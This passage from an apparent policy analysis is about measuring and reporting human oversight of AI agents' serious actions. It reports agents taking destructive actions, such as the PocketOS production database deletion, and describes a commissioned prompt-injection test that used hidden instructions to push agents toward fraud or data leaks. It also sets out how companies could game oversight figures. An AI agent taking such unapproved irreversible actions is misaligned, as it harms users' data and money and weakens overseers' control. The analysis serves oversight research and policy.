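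The calculation assumes that the calls are independent. This is reasonable for Anthropic's sample, which was drawn at random from all the traffic in that period. The calculation would be much too optimistic for a company that picked 400 sessions and read 20 serious calls in each, because a developer who approves one deletion will probably approve the next. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where k is the number of calls per session and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If ρ were 0.5, the 8,000 calls would be equivalent to about 760 independent ones, and the margin would grow to 3.6 points. For the same reason, a hundred clean results from five sessions are weak evidence.

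Some classes of action will be too small for a percentage to mean much. Statistics Canada doesn't publish the crime index for places with fewer than 1,000 people, and it adds a warning for those with fewer than 5,000. A company with four serious actions in a month should write "three of four" rather than "75%".

### Gaming the figures

Once a figure affects sales or regulation, companies have a reason to improve it with little effort. The table shows five ways A could do so without anyone looking at any additional serious actions. The weighted score uses a weight of 100.

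| What A does | Serious actions overseen | Serious rate | Weighted score | Serious actions nobody oversaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 100 | 10% | 44.8% | 90 |
| Relabels 80 unsupervised serious actions as minor | 10 of 20 | 50% | 74.5% | 10 |
| Relabels 400 overseen minor actions as serious | 410 of 500 | 82% | 81.5% | 90 |
| Splits each overseen serious action into ten approved steps | 100 of 190 | 53% | 62.0% | 90 |
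| Has one script carry out the 90 unsupervised actions | 10 of 11 | 91% | 81.1% | 1 |
| Adds 10,000 overseen file reads | 10 of 100 | 10% | 63.3% | 90 |

Each of these tricks lifts A's weighted score above B's 57.7%. Only the extra file reads leave the serious rate unchanged. The count of unsupervised serious actions is the hardest to manipulate, because here it changes only when A relabels serious actions as minor or merges them into one script. Splitting can also lower the count if it turns a large payment into many small ones that each fall below the threshold for "serious".

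Merging may happen without any intention to mislead. Agents often write a script because it is faster than making the same call ninety times. A company can guard against this by having the database or payment system record each deletion or transfer, however many tool calls produced it. The company could then publish the number of deletions beside the number of calls.

Narayanan and Nagaraj deal with padding by capping the total that an agent's tools can contribute to its risk score. In their simulation, simple addition would have put an agent with 60 read-only tools near the top tier, but the cap and their other adjustments put it in the lowest. However, four irreversible tools are enough to reach the cap, so a fifth adds nothing to the score. For an oversight score, giving each class a fixed share is a better defence against padding, because another 10,000 reads can't increase their share.

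To guard against relabelling, a company needs to fix its definitions in writing before it counts anything. The definitions will have to change as agents get new tools, and Canada's index offers a good way to handle this. Statistics Canada updates the index's weights every five years, calculates the changeover year with both the old and the new weights, and uses the ratio of the two results to join the series. A company could likewise report one quarter under both sets of definitions to show readers how much of any improvement came from the rewording.

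Publishing the size of each class lets readers spot the cruder kinds of manipulation. If A's serious class shrank from 100 actions to 20, or grew to 500, while its agent did the same work, readers would want to know why. An honest company's numbers can also change because it has started checking more thoroughly. Sherman and colleagues leave out crimes that police discover on their own initiative, such as drug possession, because those figures rise with police effort. Similarly, a company that improves its logs may find more unsupervised deletions than it did last year, and it should say that the logs changed.

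Outside auditors can check the labels. Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that a harm index would give police more reason to misclassify the gravest crimes, but note that these are few and therefore cheaper to audit. That is right for actions wrongly added to the serious class, but serious actions moved out of it are harder to find, as a classifier's misses are. But if A had hidden 80 serious actions among 9,980 labelled minor, a random sample of 500 would contain about four of them on average and have a 98% chance of containing at least one. An auditor can therefore detect relabelling on that scale with fairly little work, though not measure it precisely.

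The auditor also has to be willing to report it. Srivastava grades evidence by who produced it, from the team that runs the system up to an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. Evidence from an auditor who hopes to win next year's contract from the same company might not meet the highest grade.

### A model table

The table shows what B could publish for the month. **All the numbers in it are invented.** B has checked all 100 serious actions and a random 900 of the 9,900 minor ones, and has tested its reviewers with planted errors. The ranges are 95% intervals.

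| Class | Form of oversight | Actions | Catch rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | A person approved it before it ran | 70 | 28% (14 of 50 planted errors) | Catch rate 17–42% |
| Serious | A person watched it live | 25 | 20% (5 of 25) | Catch rate 9–39% |
| Serious | Automated reviewer only | 4 | 90% (45 of 50) | Catch rate 79–96% |
| Serious | None | 1 | – | Count complete |
| Minor | A person approved it before it ran | About 1,980 | Not tested | Count ±260 |
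| Minor | No person involved | About 7,920 | – | Count ±260 |

The separate rows keep the automated reviewer's four actions out of the human total, which is 95 of 100. They also show that people might stop far fewer mistakes than that 95% suggests. If mistakes were spread evenly over the serious actions, and reviewers did as well as they did in the test, people would stop about a quarter of the mistakes.

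Alongside the table, B should publish its definition of "serious", the date that definition last changed and the result of any audit of the labels. Suppose an auditor read the 900 sampled minor actions and found no serious ones. By the same formula as before, up to 0.33% of the minor class, or about 33 actions, could still be mislabelled. If there were 33 and nobody had overseen any of them, the true oversight rate for serious actions would be 95 of 133, or 71%.

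## What do developers disclose, and what do rules require?

Nobody seems to publish a table like the one for company B. The closest real figures come from a UK government researcher, who sorted the tools agents can use, and from Anthropic, which graded the harm in a set of Claude Code sessions. The UK data don't cover human involvement, and Anthropic compared two permission modes but did not count how many actions a person reviewed.

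### What agents' tools can do

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

The tools come from public MCP servers on the code-sharing site GitHub and the MCP registry Smithery. Stein narrowed 73,338 candidates to 19,388 genuine servers with clearly described tools. A Claude model sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or an inbox. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools to check the model, and agreement was 81% (kappa 0.7).

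Stein estimated use of these tools from download figures, which were available for only 3,854 of the servers. Over the sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of all downloads, and from 21% to 71% of downloads from servers published by registered companies. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

Downloads measure installations, though, and an agent may never call the tools it installs. Stein also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. A server with ten action tools and one reading tool adds ten to the action count, even if the agent only reads. A tool for clicking a mouse is also an action tool whether the click opens a news article or confirms a purchase. The 65% therefore can't be compared with the 0.8% of calls that Anthropic judged irreversible. Stein suggests that later studies grade actions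 by reversibility, among other things.

The study measures what agents can do but has no data on who oversees them. Stein treats an agent's autonomy as depending on how someone configures it, regardless of its tools. One company might require approval each time an agent uses a payment tool while another requires none, and both would add the same amount to the download count.

The paper's closest figure on oversight comes from an earlier survey, in which 68% of people deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. That limit applies regardless of each step's consequences, so an agent could delete a database before anyone intervened.

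### Stakes by occupation

To estimate the stakes, Stein used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Workers surveyed for O\*NET report how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances, and their answers give each occupation a score from 0 to 100. Stein matched each tool to a task and each task to an occupation, then classed scores below 50 as low-stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

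Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with more action tools for high-stakes occupations than expected from the overall pattern.

This measure rates the job, not the action. A tool that reads share prices and one that executes trades could get the same score if both are part of a trader's job. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually handled the less serious parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, processed images but didn't authorise prescriptions.

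The opposite mistake, underrating the stakes, is more worrying. Because systems administration counts as medium-stakes, a tool that can delete a production database probably would too. The PocketOS deletion would then have been rated medium-stakes, the same as editing a file.

Matching tools to tasks is also uncertain. The model agreed with people on a tool's broad area of work 78% of the time, but the people agreed only weakly with one another (kappa of 0.32). The scores are good enough to show that agents are moving into finance, but they would be a poor basis for deciding which actions a person should approve.

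### Payment tools

The number of servers with at least one payment tool rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein tracked them as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. Regulators worry that agents will make more payments in cryptocurrencies, which offer fewer ways to reverse a transaction.

The number of payment servers grew 34-fold, while the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same months, from roughly 4,888 to 177,000. Payments therefore seem to have grown about as fast as everything else, though comparing servers with tools is rough. The payment labels are rough too, since people agreed with the model's classifications 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

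A regulator could still use the count to decide which companies to question. It could usefully ask how many payments agents make, how large they are and how many a person approved. Tool downloads don't show this, but banks and payment companies could provide the information. Stein proposes tracking agents' share of all transactions, and the same records could show what share of agents' payments a person approved.

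### Severity in Claude Code sessions

Anthropic came closer to combining consequence with oversight when it announced auto mode as the default. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

A model gave each session two grades from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file was a 0, deleting rows from a production database was a 7, and an irreversible company-wide harm, such as leaking all the source code, was a 10.

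Keeping these grades separate was a good decision, since it lets a deletion count as severe even if the user requested it.

At severity 7 or above, Anthropic found harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of working in either mode. Leaving aside any harm that the flagging missed,

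harmful sessions ÷ all sessions = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm

Anthropic published only the last term. The table uses invented numbers of sessions to show why the missing term matters.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode, flagged equally often | Auto mode, flagged three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
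| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 24 | 72 |

If Anthropic's systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 ÷ 2.4), auto mode would have the higher overall rate of harm. This is possible, because people use auto mode for longer stretches of work, and longer sessions have more chances to trigger a flag. Blocked commands might also trigger flags, which would add harmless sessions to auto mode's flagged total and lower its percentage. If the systems flagged auto-mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than in the published figures.

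Users also chose their own modes, since auto mode was still optional in May and June, and those who had turned it on may have been doing different work from those who hadn't. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it graded. The difference between 6.3% and 2.4% could easily be due to chance if each group had 100 sessions, but that would be very unlikely if each had 1,000.

"Manually approved" may also overstate how much people were involved. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Some of the harmful commands in the manual sessions may therefore have run without a prompt. If so, the comparison is a fair test of manual mode as people use it, but not of human review.

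The result agrees with the experiment on 1,053 testers and, unlike that experiment, comes from people doing their own work. It is reasonable evidence that auto mode is no worse than manual mode for serious accidents. But it isn't an oversight rate, because it leaves out serious actions that did no harm.

### Do agents ask before they act?

Some developers test a model for harmful actions before release and report the results in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Asking the user before acting is one of the oldest safeguards. Operator, OpenAI's early browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some risky tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes ChatGPT agent's safeguards as an expansion of Operator's.

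In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or losing data, when tested in realistic browsing and workplace settings. These are sensible categories to test, but the result doesn't show how often the model asks the user, because a model that avoids an unauthorized purchase may have asked, refused the task or found another way to do it. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model sometimes still takes "reckless or destructive actions".

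Anthropic reports that, in real use, about 11% of the stops Claude Code makes on its own are to get approval or confirmation. We don't know how many of those requests involved serious actions, or how many serious actions Claude Code took without asking.

One outside test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, focused on irreversible harm. It used hidden instructions in 72 scenarios to try to get an agent to do something irreversible, such as send out private data or commit fraud, and ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review.

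None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but auto mode can't explain much of that, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even with permission checks bypassed. The result also leaves the true success rate uncertain. If all 720 attempts were independent, the rate would be below 0.42% with 95% confidence. But ten runs of the same scenario probably have similar outcomes, and with 72 independent attempts the limit would be 4.1%.

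Neither these sources nor Anthropic's February study gives an oversight rate for irreversible actions in real use, though developers may have calculated one privately.

Developers disclose little about the safety of their agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which covers 30 products. Fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation.

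### When the rules call for oversight

Regulators could require companies to publish the missing rate, but the main rules and guidelines don't. They also differ on what makes human oversight necessary. The table covers the EU's AI Act, guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the framework from Singapore's IMDA, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and three US states' laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models.

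| Rule or guidance | Legal force | What calls for oversight | Must anyone report oversight by class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest | The system's intended use, then its risks | No |
| Spanish guidance | Advice on existing data protection law | Three risky features in one agent | No |
| IMDA's framework | Voluntary | High stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour or a limit set by the user | No |
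| Singapore Consensus | None | The action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | Binding | No rule for individual actions; the laws address catastrophic risk | No |

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

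The Act assigns risk to the system and its intended use. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, so Article 14 covers it even when it is only scheduling an interview. A coding agent usually isn't high-risk, even if it can delete a company's database. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists coding agents as subject to transparency duties and sometimes cybersecurity law, but not the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 probably wouldn't cover an agent like the one at PocketOS.

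The Act comes closer to weighing each action in its rules for high-risk systems. Oversight has to be "appropriate and proportionate", and the provider's risk assessment determines when a person must be able to step in. The Act therefore doesn't require approval of every action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests confirmation prompts, undo functions and adjustable limits for actions whose irreversibility creates an unacceptable risk. It also recommends that software waiting for approval of one action pause only the steps that depend on it. An agent waiting to send a payment could then carry on with the rest of the accounts, which would avoid much of the delay caused by asking for approval.

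Gardhouse and colleagues identify a serious weakness in the Act. It requires providers to design and explain oversight measures, but doesn't clearly require the companies that deploy the system to implement them. Deployers must assign competent overseers, monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks appear. They also decide which credentials an agent gets, so the consequences of its actions depend largely on them.

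Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that it will always be possible to stop an agent or reverse its actions. A rollback needs a safe earlier state, and some actions leave none. This is a good reason to require oversight before irreversible actions, but under Article 14 that requirement depends on the risk assessment.

Complying with the Act could still give providers the data to calculate a separate review rate for each class of action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a provider can't prove that oversight took place unless it records each proposed action, the level of oversight it received, and the responsible person's decision and reasons. A provider with these records could easily calculate how often people reviewed its agents' irreversible actions, but Article 14 doesn't require it to do so or to publish the result.

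Spain's data protection authority issued guidance on agents in February 2026. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the authority advises against letting an agent combine three things without human oversight: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking autonomous action that affects people. This rule works well for catching leaks that no single call would reveal. It would have helped less at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the database without any untrusted input.

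### Singapore's guidance

Under IMDA's framework, organisations should decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and irreversible actions are one of the triggers. Of the official documents in the table, the framework gives the most direct support for sorting individual actions by consequence. However, it is voluntary, and each organisation defines its own checkpoints.

The Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries. Its companion report on agents recommends matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It also calls for research on how people use agents after deployment and how their oversight changes, but it does not ask companies to publish rates.

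Under the companion report's proposal, companies could relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This works well for edits and test runs, which produce a long record quickly and at little risk, but less well for irreversible actions. Even 299 production deletions without a mistake wouldn't rule out an error rate just under 1%, and at that rate review is still worthwhile because a mistaken deletion can do so much damage. Most companies would never collect enough deletions to justify removing review based on the agent's record alone.

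### US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and developers must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois will also require annual independent audits starting in 2028.

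These laws cover disasters much larger than a lost database. In California, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The dangers listed in the law include a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision. But the PocketOS deletion would fall far below the threshold, as would nearly every action that a company might reasonably call high-consequence.

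The state laws require disclosure but don't specify how people should supervise an agent. A legislature could add oversight rates to what the published frameworks or the audits must cover.

### Is it too early for a mandate?

Anthropic argues that it is too early to require people and agents to interact in particular ways. It says that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It cites as evidence that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. It would prefer rules to focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene.

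Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, points out that users drift towards monitoring even when a product is designed to make them approve each action. Microsoft has argued to the US government that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer.

None of the rules in the table requires a person to approve every action. Anthropic's case against such a requirement is strong, and its later experiment with testers made it stronger. A more realistic proposal is to require human involvement in a few kinds of action. Stein, for instance, suggests that regulators could require human authentication for large financial transfers and legal registrations.

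The evidence from Claude Code is a weaker argument against a narrow requirement like that. As Anthropic notes, software is unusually easy to supervise by monitoring, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. They can't do this with a bank transfer, because the money has already gone by the time they see the result. Claude Code's design may also explain some of the shift away from approvals, since its default at the time pushed new users towards approving actions one by one.

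If people approve most of the dangerous commands they see, a narrow law requiring them to review large transfers will prevent only some of the bad ones. That may still be worthwhile when a single mistake costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it depends on how often reviewers catch bad payments, which nobody has measured in real work.

Reporting by class avoids most of this dispute because it doesn't prescribe any form of interaction. Suppose a rule required companies to publish a table like company B's, showing how many of their irreversible actions received each form of oversight. A company that relied entirely on an automated reviewer could comply by reporting zero human approvals, without adding any approval prompts.

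Figures for each class of action would also help test Anthropic's preferred standard, which is whether someone is "in a position" to intervene. That depends on the action. A developer who glances at the log every ten minutes can intervene in a long series of edits but not in a nine-second deletion. The figures would at least show how many irreversible actions ran while nobody was watching.

Reporting a human oversight rate of zero looks bad, though, even if the automated reviewer catches more mistakes than people would, so a nervous company might add approval prompts just to raise the number. That would bring back the friction Anthropic warns about without any law requiring it. Publishing catch rates beside the oversight rates would reduce this pressure, because a company with a good automated reviewer could show that it works.

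It is also unclear who should report. A model developer sees only part of what its customers do with their agents, so its figures for them would be incomplete. The companies that deploy agents know more, but there are many of them, and a small firm whose agents take four serious actions a month has little to report. It makes sense to start with developers' own products, such as Claude Code and Codex, because one company controls both the permission system and the logs.

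Differences in how companies define terms are a stronger reason not to rank them than not to require reports. Companies have published neither their rates nor their definitions. If they did, readers could follow each company's rate over time and argue about its definition. Anthropic hasn't opposed this kind of reporting. It urges developers to invest in monitoring agents after release, and in its February study it extracted totals from nearly a million calls without anyone having to read customers' data by hand.
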